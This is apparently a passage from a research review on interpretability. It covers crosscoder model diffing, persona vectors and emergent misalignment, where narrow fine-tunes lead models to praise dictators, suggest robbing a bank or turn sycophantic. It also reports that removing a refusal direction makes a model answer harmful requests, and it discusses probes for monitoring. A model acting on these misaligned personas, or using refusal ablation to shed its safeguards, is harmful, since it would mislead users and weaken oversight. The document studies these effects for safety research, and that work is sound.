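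Minder and colleagues found signs of latent decoupling in their L1 crosscoder. It had 109 pairs of latents, each with one chat-only and one base-only latent, whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents were mostly active in different contexts, so the chat model may represent these concepts as the base model does but use them in different contexts. The other pairs overlapped more, as expected under latent decoupling.

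### Checking the latents with latent scaling

To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues ask how much of a chat-only latent is present in the base model's actual activations. They find the multiple β of the latent's chat direction that best fits them,

β^base = argmin_β Σ_i ‖β f_j(x_i) d_j^chat − h^base(x_i)‖²,

where the sum runs over tokens, and do the same for the chat model. If the latent is either on or off, β is proportional to the concept's strength multiplied by the probability that the concept is present when the latent is active. The ratio ν = β^base/β^chat is near 0 for a concept found only in the chat model and near 1 for one that both models represent equally.

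They also compute the ratio separately for two parts of the activations. The error ratio uses the part that the rest of the dictionary fails to reconstruct, and the reconstruction ratio uses the part that the whole dictionary reconstructs. The two examples above give different results.

| Concept | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Absent from the base model | 0 | 0 |
| Strength 3 in chat and 1 in base, with the base direction shrunk to zero | 0.33 | 0 |
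| Equal strength in both, divided between two latents | 0 | 1 |

With real activations, even a feature that the base model lacks may have a ratio somewhat above zero, because its direction overlaps with those of other features. Minder and colleagues therefore classify a latent as specific to the chat model if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

Most of the 3,176 chat-only latents from the L1 crosscoder failed this test. Those that failed were also harder to interpret, which probably explains part of the difficulty that Lindsey and colleagues had with Claude. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues give another reason in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*. An exclusive latent reduces the error in only one model, while a shared latent reduces it in both. When the dictionary is too small to hold every concept, an exclusive latent has to be active more often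 to reduce the total error as much, so it tends to combine unrelated concepts.

### Counting latents instead of penalising their length

Minder and colleagues then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active latents. For each batch of tokens, it ranks all the latent activations by f_j(‖d_j^base‖ + ‖d_j^chat‖) and keeps only the largest, an average of 100 per token. The loss no longer penalizes long directions, so training has no reason to shrink a base direction that improves the reconstruction. BatchTopK also discourages decoupling, because two separate latents take up two of the kept activations, while one shared latent takes up only one.

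| Latents in Gemma 2 2B | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only latents with ν above 0.6 | 2,132 | 1 |

The remaining latents have scores between these categories. The same pattern appeared in two Llama models. BatchTopK left 97 chat-only latents in the 8-billion-parameter model and 17 in the 1-billion-parameter one.

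The figure of 134 depends on the cut-off of 0.9, so it shouldn't be read as a count of everything that chat training added. When Minder and colleagues used latent scaling, 301 latents in the BatchTopK dictionary scored below 0.2 and 979 below 0.4. The budget also favours shared latents, because one that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, 1.2 in total, is chosen over a chat-only latent that reduces it by 1. When Minder and colleagues gave each model its own budget, they got more chat-only latents, but the additional ones showed decoupling.

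Later fine-tuning changed even less by this measure. Minder and colleagues compared the Gemma chat model with a version trained further on medical text, and a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with a version trained further by reinforcement learning. The BatchTopK crosscoders found no latents exclusive to either fine-tune. The L1 crosscoders found 246 and 59 respectively, but more than 95% of them were false positives. This is good evidence that specialised training mostly reuses existing features, although neither fine-tune was meant to change the model's character.

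Some shared latents also have different directions in the base and chat models. In the L1 dictionary, 90% of shared latents had a cosine above 0.9 between the two directions, but in the BatchTopK dictionary only 61% did. For the other 39%, the directions differed by about 26 degrees or more, which would be a substantial change for a steering vector or a probe. We can't tell how much of the gap between the dictionaries comes from their training methods, and Minder and colleagues left the shared latents mostly unexplored. A direction for sycophancy could easily be among those that changed.

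### Whether the latents change what the model writes

A latent can be specific to the chat model and still have no effect on its answers. To test for this, Minder and colleagues took the base model's activations at layer 13 of 26, added the chat directions of selected latents, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They measured how far the resulting next-word predictions were from the unmodified chat model's using the KL divergence, which is zero if two sets of probabilities are identical. The starting gap was the divergence before they added any directions.

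Using all the latents closed 59% of this gap over whole answers and 78% over the nine tokens after the first. To test the norm score, they took the 3,176 highest-scoring latents in the BatchTopK dictionary, matching the number taken from the L1 crosscoder, and split them in half by score. On the early tokens, the top half closed 50% of the gap and the bottom half 6%. In the L1 dictionary, the top half did no better than the bottom half, so the score does not identify which latents matter there.

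The top half contains 1,588 latents, nearly twelve times as many as the 134 chat-only ones, so the test doesn't show that the 134 produce half of the difference between the models. It supports the ranking but doesn't trace a circuit.

The dictionary captures the beginning of an answer better than the rest. Minder and colleagues also tried adding only what the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct in the chat model. Over whole answers, this brought the predictions slightly closer to the chat model's than adding the reconstruction did, but on the early tokens it did far worse. The first few words often settle whether the model refuses, but a tone that builds up over several paragraphs could depend on something the dictionary misses.

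### The markers between turns

Chat models receive conversations formatted with special tokens, called template tokens, that mark who is speaking and where each turn begins and ends. About 40% of the chat-only latents activate mainly on these tokens. In another test, Minder and colleagues used the chat model's activations at the template tokens and the base model's everywhere else. This did as well as adding the top half of the latents, or slightly better. Much of what makes the chat model behave differently is therefore concentrated at a few positions in the text.

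One reason for caution is that the base model may not have learned to represent the chat template's markers meaningfully. Kissane and colleagues' *Open source replication of Anthropic's crosscoder paper*, which trained an L1 crosscoder on the same two models, avoided Gemma's official template because it often breaks the base model, and used "User" and "Assistant" in ordinary text instead. If the base model's activations at the markers are close to meaningless, almost anything the chat model computes there will look new, even if the base model can represent the same concept elsewhere.

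The results fit this explanation only loosely. In that dictionary, 265 of the 16,384 latents (1.6%) were chat-only, compared with 4.3% in the L1 dictionary that Minder and colleagues trained with the template. They suggest that the missing template and the smaller dictionary may both have contributed to the difference.

### Latents related to character

Several of the chat-only latents concern how the model presents itself and what it is willing to do. One is active on questions about personal experiences, emotions and preferences, especially Gemma's own. Its activation reached 57 on "When were you scared?" but only 16 on "When are people scared?" Others are active when a user states something false, when the model lacks access to the information it needs, or after a joke.

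The latents related to refusal are surprisingly specific. One had an activation of 76 on a request for bomb-making instructions but zero on a message expressing dislike of French people. Another had an activation of zero on the bomb request and 48 on the message about French people. A third was active on both, and also on a question about sex, so it seems to track sensitive content in general. A fourth is active after the model has refused. Refusal therefore involves at least several features in this model, even though researchers can switch it on and off with a single direction. Minder and colleagues don't show that training split a single base-model feature into these latents.

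Steering gives some evidence that these latents affect behaviour. Minder and colleagues added two of them, separately, to the activations for a harmless question about making cheese. With the latent for harmful instructions, the model said it couldn't give instructions for making cheese at home and mentioned safety precautions. With the latent for stereotypes, at five times the strength, it warned about harmful stereotypes. It still went on to discuss cheese in both cases. They don't report a control with random vectors for this test, but each response raised a concern that matched the latent added, which a general disturbance would be unlikely to produce.

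The latents that Minder and colleagues describe represent what the user has asked for and what kind of answer is due. None of them represents a disposition like malice or sycophancy. Chat training could leave the dispositions in place and add features that detect when to express them, as we would expect from the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues. However, Minder and colleagues selected these examples because they were interpretable, and looked at only one layer of a small model.

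### New features or old ones in new places

Minder and colleagues say that they can't distinguish features learned in chat training from existing ones that now respond to different text. This is because each crosscoder latent has a single activation f_j that both models share. Suppose the base model has a feature for danger that is active in thrillers, and in the chat model the same feature is also active on requests for weapons. A shared latent can describe the thrillers. On the requests, it would have to be active in the chat model but not in the base model, so the crosscoder needs an additional chat-only latent with the same direction.

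Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced this with synthetic data. They built two artificial models from a common pool of features and varied how often each feature was active in both at once. When a feature was rarely active in both at once, the crosscoder labelled it as exclusive to one model, even though both models had it.

We can partly check for this by comparing directions, because a chat-only latent that is an old feature in a new place should point the same way as some shared or base-only latent. Minder and colleagues found no such pair with a cosine above 0.9 in the BatchTopK dictionary. This makes simple reuse less likely for the 134 latents, but the threshold is strict, since 39% of the shared latents have a cosine below 0.9 between their own base and chat directions. The check would also miss a chat-only latent that combines several old features.

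In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders only on the base versions of six models from three families, then applied them to the chat versions. On text where the two versions' activations differed most, only 10% to 50% of the features active in either version were active in both, but the autoencoders still reconstructed the chat activations fairly well. They conclude that fine-tuning mainly changes when existing features are active.

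To study refusal in the same Gemma 2 2B, they first computed the chat model's refusal direction from its activations on harmful and harmless requests. Then they chose the 64 features in the base dictionary whose activity in the chat model rose most on harmful requests, and combined them to match the refusal direction as closely as possible. The combination had a cosine of 0.51 with the refusal direction, compared with about 0.17 for the best combination of 64 random directions in the model's 2,304 dimensions. Removing the combination from the chat model's activations cut the share of safe answers to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, as much as removing the refusal direction did.

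With the 64 features that rose most in the base model instead, the cosine was 0.34 and about 70% of the answers stayed safe. Only five features appeared in both sets. So the base model already has features that can form a working refusal direction, but harmful requests don't strongly activate most of them until after chat training.

This is strong evidence that refusal reuses old features, but it doesn't rule out that chat training added new ones. A cosine of 0.51 leaves about three quarters of the refusal direction, measured by squared length, outside the 64 features, and the chat-only latents could lie in that remainder. A more direct test would be to try to build the chat-only refusal latents out of base features, which neither group did.

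If an old feature has begun to respond to new text, someone monitoring the model can still measure it with a probe along its direction, but a high score no longer means quite the same thing. If chat training has added a feature in a new direction, a probe trained on the base model may never detect it.

### Features that appear and vanish during pretraining

Crosscoders can also compare more than two versions of a model. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) trained them on sets of pretraining checkpoints from Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models with about 1 billion parameters each. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) also adapts crosscoders to follow features across pretraining. Bayazit and colleagues studied grammar, particularly subject-verb agreement, so their results bear on character only by analogy.

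They estimated how much the model's preference for the correct verb would weaken without each latent at each checkpoint, because the lengths of the directions measure how strongly a feature is present but not whether the model needs it for a task. They then divided the size of this effect at each checkpoint by the total over all the checkpoints. A latent that matters equally at three checkpoints scores (0.33, 0.33, 0.33), and one that matters only at the last scores (0, 0, 1).

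The Pythia comparison used checkpoints at 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. Early on, the important latents responded to particular words or parts of words. One for the noun "woman" scored (0.55, 0.10, 0.34) across the three checkpoints. Later latents responded to grammatical classes, such as one for prepositions that scored (0.00, 0.01, 0.99). Accuracy on the task hardly changed after 4 billion tokens, and the last two checkpoints shared many important latents, but others faded and new ones replaced them. In BLOOM, which was trained on many languages, latents for single languages gave way to latents shared by several.

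Behaviour can therefore stay stable while the features behind it change considerably, and the same could be true of character. The persona vectors in OLMo-3-7B kept their effect through much of pretraining while they turned by about 70 degrees. One possible explanation is that more general features gradually replaced narrow ones. Nobody has tested this by training a crosscoder on those checkpoints and looking for the latents that make up each persona vector.

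The timing of individual features in these experiments is less certain. Bayazit and colleagues give a loss with the same summed penalty as the original crosscoder, so decoupling could split one lasting feature into an early latent and a late one. Each latent would have an effect at only one checkpoint, and their measure would show one feature vanishing and another appearing. The general trend from words to grammatical classes is more certain, because decoupled latents would represent the same concept and so couldn't produce that trend.

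### A dictionary with reserved space for differences

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) addresses the remaining bias toward shared latents. Its Dedicated Feature Crosscoder divides the dictionary in advance into latents for model A, latents for model B and shared latents. Latents assigned to one model can't contribute to the reconstruction of the other.

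Jiralerspong and Bricken tested their modified crosscoder on synthetic data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one of two artificial models. It recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder, especially when the dictionary was small, but usually also produced more false positives. They think this tradeoff is worthwhile for safety audits, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than examining a harmless one.

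They then compared models from different developers. Between Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B, the method found a latent in Llama for American exceptionalism and several in Qwen for Chinese government narratives, while a standard crosscoder found only one broad latent of this kind. Such a comparison can show how two finished models differ, but not when either model acquired those differences. The method is also unsuited to counting what training adds, because the researcher decides beforehand how many latents each model gets. It would reserve the same number of latents for new features even if a fine-tune had added none.

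One of their experiments concerns character directly. They extracted persona vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination from Llama and compared them with all 131,072 latents in the dictionary. The highest cosine similarity was 0.38 for sycophancy, 0.35 for evil and 0.26 for hallucination, so no single latent corresponded to any of these traits. They then translated each vector into Qwen by finding the shared latents closest to it and combining those latents' directions in Qwen. The translated sycophancy vector made Qwen flatter users much as the original made Llama do.

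This suggests that the two models represent sycophancy through shared features, even though different developers trained them. A search for new latents could also miss a change in character. If a persona vector combines many shared latents, fine-tuning could make a model more sycophantic by activating those latents more often, and a crosscoder might still show no new latents.

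## Fine-tunes that change a model's character

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow subject can change how it behaves on unrelated subjects. In the best-known case, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. A model trained this way begins to praise dictators and recommend crimes in response to questions unrelated to code (Nadaf, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, 2026). Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and in 6% on a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course, so it seems to depend on what the answers imply about their author.

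Fine-tuning that changes a model's character is a useful test of stability because very little training produces a large change. Directions found before the fine-tune can still be used to predict and steer the change. But directions computed afterwards only partly match the old ones, and removing an old direction from a misaligned model leaves most of the misbehaviour in place.

### Position along a direction

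A model's position along a direction is the average projection of its activations onto a fixed vector v. Fine-tuning shifts this position by

s = v̂ᵀ(h̄_after − h̄_before),

where v̂ is v scaled to length one and the bars mean averages over the same prompts. Suppose ordinary answers project to 1 on an evil vector before fine-tuning and to 4 afterwards. The model has moved by 3, but that doesn't tell us whether the vector still separates evil answers from harmless ones. Finding out takes examples of both from the fine-tuned model. Much of the best-known work on emergent misalignment measures only the position.

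### The toxic persona latent in GPT-4o

Fine-tuning on wrong answers can make a model broadly misaligned, as insecure code does. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and each set had this effect. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Reinforcement learning often had the same effect on o3-mini, a reasoning model, when the grader rewarded wrong answers. Because a grader supplies only a score and no text to imitate, Wang and colleagues suspect that the training draws on something the model already represents.

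To look for it, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on middle-layer activations from a sample of GPT-4o's pretraining data. They then applied it to the chat model before and after fine-tuning. On 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, they measured how much fine-tuning raised each latent's average activation, and ranked the latents by their average rise across nine misaligned models. They steered GPT-4o with each of 1,000 candidates and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment with no more than 10% of answers incoherent.

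The strongest of these latents ranked tenth by how much its activation rose. In pretraining text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" latent. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. The same direction therefore affects the model's behavior both before and after fine-tuning. Several of the other nine latents relate to sarcasm, including one that is active on long passages of satirical bad advice.

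Wang and colleagues could perfectly separate the misaligned models they examined from the aligned ones by how much the toxic persona latent rose, using activations on a single prompt. The test is not fully independent, because they had used some of the same misaligned models to rank the latents. The latent also rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the model still scored zero for misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared only once the bad share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. Wang and colleagues see the rise at 5% as an early warning. Anyone using the latent to decide which models to release would have to settle whether flagging such a model counts as a false alarm.

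Undoing the change took very little data. Wang and colleagues took the model trained on insecure code and gave it 35 training steps on secure code, with four examples per step. This left 0.1% of answers misaligned, and the same number of steps on correct health advice left 0.5%. Such a quick recovery is easier to explain if fine-tuning mostly moved the model along existing directions than if it built a new character. On a wider set of tests, however, some kinds of misbehaviour were still above their original level after 180 steps, and the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code.

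Wang and colleagues explain the breadth of the effect much as the persona selection model does. In their account, fine-tuning strengthens a misaligned character learned in pretraining, which also brings out the rest of that character's behaviour. But the fine-tunes don't all strengthen the same mixture of latents. Training on obviously wrong advice strengthened the latents for satire and for sarcasm in fiction, while training on subtly wrong advice strengthened one for understatement. Models trained on obviously wrong advice also gave more absurd answers.

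### Predicting the change from the training data

Chen, Arditi and colleagues studied the same question using persona vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination (inventing facts). Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) summarises their experiments on Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers built training sets that bring out these traits, some directly and others as a side effect. A model trained on a set containing only wrong answers to school mathematics problems showed all three traits.

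Across these fine-tunes, the shift along a persona vector correlated strongly with the change in the matching trait. Chen and colleagues could also predict the change before training began. For each example, they compared the training answer with the answer that the original model would have given:

projection difference = mean of v̂ᵀ(h(training answer) − h(model's own answer)).

A large positive value for the sycophancy vector means that the training answers are more sycophantic, by this measure, than what the model would have written. Training on datasets with larger differences produced more of the trait. The method also worked on real conversations between users and chatbots. Training on the examples with the highest sycophancy values made models more sycophantic than training on random examples did, even after a language model had filtered out openly sycophantic answers. The high-scoring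 examples included requests for romantic role-play.

The vector used for these predictions must have come from the instruct model before the fine-tune, since no later version existed. Its ability to predict the outcome of later training is good evidence that it remains relevant. But a correlation can't rule out that the direction has turned. If the fine-tuned models' own evil direction had a cosine of 0.5 with the old vector, and every fine-tune moved the model along the new direction, each shift's projection onto the old vector would be half the size of the shift, and the correlation with the trait scores would be just as strong.

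Chen and colleagues also used the vectors to counter the change. Steering against a vector after training reduced the trait but made the model less capable. Steering towards the trait during training worked better, with little or no loss on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Anthropic compares this to a vaccine. The added vector already supplies the shift that would help the model fit the data, so training is less likely to build that shift into the weights.

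Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, tried the opposite intervention, steering Qwen2.5 models away from a misalignment direction while training them on bad medical advice. The share of misaligned answers rose from about 19% to 28% in the 32B model and from about 24% to 50% in the 7B model, while steering in random directions didn't raise it. Training probably compensated for the steering, which fits the explanation above.

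### How much of the change lies along the direction

Only a small part of the change fine-tuning makes to a model's activations lies along a persona direction. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code and measured the cosine between the total change in average activations and a misalignment direction. The highest value was 0.17, for the smallest LoRA they tried. Even then, 97% of the change, by squared length, lay in other directions.

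Much of the movement from fine-tuning was a general return towards the base model. The fine-tunes of the instruct model moved in directions that had cosines of 0.75 to 0.80 with the direction from the instruct model back to the base model. Training on secure code produced as much of this movement as training on insecure code, so it doesn't cause emergent misalignment. It could still disturb a monitor that has nothing to do with character.

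The training method also mattered. When Drake and Eberstadt trained the instruct model with LoRA, 3.4% of its answers became misaligned, compared with 0.3% when they trained all the weights on the same data. The fully trained model moved slightly away from the misalignment direction. They suggest that full training can adjust enough parameters to teach the model insecure coding without changing its persona, while a small LoRA can fit the data more easily by strengthening an existing persona. But training on bad medical advice made more than 20% of answers misaligned with either method.

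The measured shift also depends on the text. When Drake and Eberstadt used answers unrelated to their misalignment tests, the LoRA versions of the instruct model also moved slightly away from the direction, though less than the fully trained version did. An auditor can therefore get different positions for the same model by using different sets of prompts.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) relates this variation to each prompt's distance from the average training prompt in the original model's activations. Among the 822 test prompts, the closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answers were. The correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 across 12 fine-tunes. Li and colleagues averaged the harm scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer, so the relationship for single prompts is probably weaker. Models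 that they had only told to be evil showed no consistent pattern. They conclude that emergent misalignment is not a general switch to an evil persona. A more moderate reading is that the fine-tune strengthens such a persona mainly in contexts that resemble its training data.

### Similar features in four open models

GPT-4o's weights are private, but the main result holds in open models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two Gemma models, a Llama and a Qwen on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law and security. After fine-tuning, between 17% and 35% of the models' answers were misaligned. They compared each fine-tune with a second one trained on good answers in the same field, rather than with the original model. This cancels changes due to the subject matter.

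In all four models, the bad answers raised features for jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions), sarcasm, manipulation and role-play. They lowered features for refusal, empathy and the Assistant's identity. Each model has its own dictionary of features, so these features are similar across models but not identical. Most of the features that changed had no obvious connection to character.

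Vetter and colleagues selected 126 candidate features by their descriptions and steered the aligned models with them. Twenty-five caused misalignment. The strongest, a "harmful jailbreak persona" in Gemma 3 27B, made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning the same model. Randomly chosen features from the same lists almost never had an effect. Steering could also reduce misalignment, which fell from 23% to 2% in the medical fine-tune when they strengthened a Llama feature for claims about the Assistant's role.

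The amount a feature's activation rose during fine-tuning didn't predict how strongly the feature steered the model, and steering against some of the features that caused the most misalignment didn't remove it. So a large change in activation is a reason to investigate a feature, but weak evidence that it drives the behaviour.

They also asked what kind of text these features come from. The four models' training data is not public, so they searched a million web documents from the open corpus behind OLMo 3 for the ones that most activated each of 23 features. They found stories about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and ironic or mocking opinion pieces. Training a model on the top documents for a feature raised that feature in 21 of 23 cases.

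Yet these human-written documents didn't make the models coherently misaligned. At the most effective setting, under 5% of answers were misaligned and about a third were incoherent. When Gemma 3 was fine-tuned on questions and answers that a language model had made from the same material, up to 10% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 4% for questions and answers based on random documents. One explanation Vetter and colleagues offer for the effect of the format is that fine-tuning on questions and answers attaches an existing persona to the Assistant's role, which plain web text doesn't do. Vetter and colleagues didn't add or remove the human-written documents during pretraining, so they can't conclude that those documents created the features.

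### Refitting the direction after fine-tuning

Several groups have computed new directions in fine-tuned models, but most compared them only with one another. Drake and Eberstadt also compared theirs with a vector from before the fine-tune. They used Chen and colleagues' method to build an evil vector in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, then computed misalignment directions from the answers of models fine-tuned on insecure code. The cosines between the evil vector and the misalignment directions were 0.35 to 0.55. With whitening, the cosines fell to between 0.07 and 0.17.

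The old vector and the new ones came from different prompts as well as different versions of the model, so these figures don't show that fine-tuning turned the direction that far. In OLMo-3, changing only the prompts gave cosines below 0.5 within one checkpoint. Isolating the effect of fine-tuning would again require computing every vector from the same set of texts.

The old and new directions also had different effects. Adding the old vector to the original instruct model made 11.5% of answers misaligned, while adding a vector of the same length from an insecure-code fine-tune had no effect in 800 answers. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that the new direction contains components that correspond to misalignment only in the fine-tuned model.

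Removing directions gave the reverse result. In a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, projecting out its own misalignment direction cut misaligned answers from about 21% to 10%. With the old vector projected out instead, 27% of answers were misaligned. The comparison is unfair to the old vector, because it worked best at the last layer, where little computation remains, and removing it from every layer made the model incoherent. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an old vector that can cause a trait can also remove it.

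Nadaf had somewhat more success with an old representation, perhaps because it covered several dimensions. To find it in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, Nadaf ran each answer through the model twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt that described the speaker as cautious. The answer's wording was the same in both runs, so it couldn't produce the difference between them.

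Removing this subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace left them at 27.5%. The model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained on, so the intervention may have kept it from learning that advice at all, not just from generalizing it. Removing the same subspace from a model that had already become misaligned cut misaligned answers by only 36%. The remaining misaligned answers may depend on directions outside the subspace, or removal during generation may be a weaker intervention. Nadaf's measurements can't distinguish between these explanations.

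### Whether separate fine-tunes share one direction

If every harmful fine-tune moved a model along one common direction, a single probe could detect them all. Soligo and colleagues concluded in 2025 that misaligned fine-tunes converge on such a direction, and reported cosines mostly above 0.8. Later studies show that this convergence depends on the datasets. For example, *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) computed a separate direction for harmful answers in each of six fine-tunes. The table gives some of the results, all from models with 32 billion parameters.

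| Training data of the two fine-tunes | Model | Source | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad medical and bad financial advice | OLMo-3.1 | Li and colleagues | 0.77 |
| Bad medical advice and insecure code | OLMo-3.1 | Li and colleagues | −0.04 |
| Bad medical advice and unpopular artistic tastes | Qwen2.5 | Li and colleagues | 0.80 |
| Bad medical advice and the same advice written as code | Qwen2.5 | Li and colleagues | 0.46 |
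| Bad legal and bad security advice | Qwen2.5 | Weckauff and colleagues | 0.81 |
| Bad financial and bad extreme-sports advice | Qwen2.5 | Drake and Eberstadt | 0.57 (whitened 0.04) |
| Bad medical advice and insecure code | Qwen2.5 | Drake and Eberstadt | Whitened 0.27 |

The format of the data explains part of the spread. Fine-tunes on conversational answers have similar directions even when one dataset contains dangerous medical advice and the other only odd tastes. Writing the same medical advice as code lowers the cosine to 0.46. The choice of measure also matters, because whitening removes nearly all the similarity between the financial and sports directions. Random variation between training runs can't account for such low values, since Drake and Eberstadt repeated the insecure-code fine-tune with different random seeds and got directions with cosines of 0.75 to 0.84. The two groups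 still disagree about medical advice and insecure code, which were the most similar pair in Drake and Eberstadt's whitened comparison but unrelated in Li and colleagues' OLMo model.

Removing a direction found in one fine-tune can make another fine-tune more misaligned. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the OLMo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own direction reduced this to 1.3%, while removing the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.3%. Removing a random direction would be a useful comparison, but the result shows that removing one fine-tune's direction won't correct every other fine-tune.

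Nadaf reports a much higher similarity of 0.90 among three fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-14B, compared with 0.11 for random ones. This figure compares how far and in which direction each fine-tune moved the model's activations, while the low figures compare how each model separates its misaligned answers from its aligned ones, so the results don't contradict each other. All three fine-tunes also used conversational advice, where Li and colleagues found high cosines too.

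Two models can share a harm direction and still differ in character. Weckauff and colleagues found that a probe for harmful answers trained on any one of their six fine-tunes worked better than chance on the other five. But when they asked the models whether a description of an aligned or a misaligned AI fitted them better, those trained on financial, medical and sports advice chose the misaligned description at least 96% of the time. Those trained on insecure code, security and legal advice always chose the aligned one, although they also gave many harmful answers.

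Within each model, the direction for harmful answers was nearly perpendicular to the direction for describing itself as harmful, so fine-tuning can move a model far along the first and much less along the second. If a single malicious persona governed both behaviour and self-description, fine-tuning would have moved the model along both. Asking a model about its character is therefore a poor substitute for testing how it behaves.

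### Attention heads that the fine-tunes have in common

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for the components that write to misalignment directions. They used three LoRA fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on medical, financial and sports advice. They copied the output of one attention head at a time from a fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far this moved the original's activations towards the fine-tune's misalignment direction.

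The same three heads ranked among the top five of 368 in every fine-tune. Haseeb and Tahir then restored the original output of each model's top five heads while the model generated its answers.

| Training data | Misaligned answers | Top five heads restored | Five random heads restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

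The answers stayed coherent. The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable between fine-tunes. Putting one fine-tune's head outputs into another reproduced 59% to 119% of their effect on the probability the model assigned to a set of misaligned answers.

This is some of the most direct evidence that separate fine-tunes change the same components, but it doesn't identify a full circuit. A head's output can change because its input from earlier layers changed, so the heads may only pass on a change that began in those layers. Haseeb and Tahir also tested just nine prompts, and all three fine-tunes started from the same weights and used conversational advice. An insecure-code fine-tune would be a harder test because the directions diverge most there.

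### What a dictionary from pretraining would miss

Wang and colleagues trained their dictionary on pretraining text because they expected the important representations to form there. This choice limits what they could find, because the dictionary would have no latent for a feature that fine-tuning created in a new direction. Such a feature would end up in the part of the activations that the dictionary fails to reconstruct, or would appear as small increases in several unrelated latents. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their method, which can show only that existing features became stronger or weaker.

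A fixed dictionary can also hide a rotation. Suppose fine-tuning makes the toxic persona three times as strong but rotates its direction by 30 degrees. The old direction would still pick up 87% of it, so the latent would appear to rise to about 2.6 times its original strength, just as it would after a smaller increase with no rotation.

Wang and colleagues expected the problem to be small after a short fine-tune, and suggest that longer training may require crosscoders. But ordinary crosscoders have trouble with short fine-tunes as well. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, point out that a narrow fine-tune changes activations rarely and by small amounts. The usual bias towards shared latents therefore tends to hide such changes. Their version adds a term to the loss,

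‖(h^tuned − h^original) − Σ_j f_j (d_j^tuned − d_j^original)‖²,

where the sum runs only over latents reserved for differences. It also trains on answers written by both models, which makes the differences more frequent.

In a misaligned fine-tune, this method found a latent that was active on role-play, manipulation and sexual content, and also on cryptocurrency and risky investments. That mixture may describe what the fine-tune changed better than a clean "toxic persona" does. As with other crosscoders, this doesn't show that the latent is new, particularly since Kassem and colleagues reserve 80% of the dictionary in advance for differences between the models.

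## Whether post-training changes what a model represents or how it uses it

Training can leave a direction in place but change the layers that turn it into behaviour. Laubrock looked for this in six base models and their post-trained versions by comparing what probes can detect in each model with what the model answers. The models represented the information needed for a correct answer both before and after post-training. Post-training mostly changed how they used that information, which made one kind of judgment worse and another better. These judgments were about texts rather than character traits, so the results bear on character only by analogy.

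### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The idea that post-training adds little is older than the research on personas. *LIMA* (2023) proposed what became known as the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model's knowledge and capabilities "are learned almost entirely during pre-training" and later training teaches it which format to use with users. The main evidence was that 1,000 examples were enough to turn a base model into a good assistant. Critics replied that performance on many tasks keeps improving with much more training than that.

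The two sides partly talked past each other because nobody had defined "knowledge". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced it with a measurable quantity,

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given the weights θ.

The program can contain training examples, small changes to the weights or a prompt. The hypothesis then claims that many hard tasks need only a short program once you have a pretrained model. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance. But getting the best performance from a pretrained checkpoint typically took megabytes to gigabytes, while post-trained checkpoints needed far less. Post-training can therefore make an ability much more accessible, even if it was already there.

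If the hypothesis holds for character, trait directions should survive post-training, but the model should use them differently afterward. Program lengths can't test this because they don't show what changed inside the model.

### Human or AI

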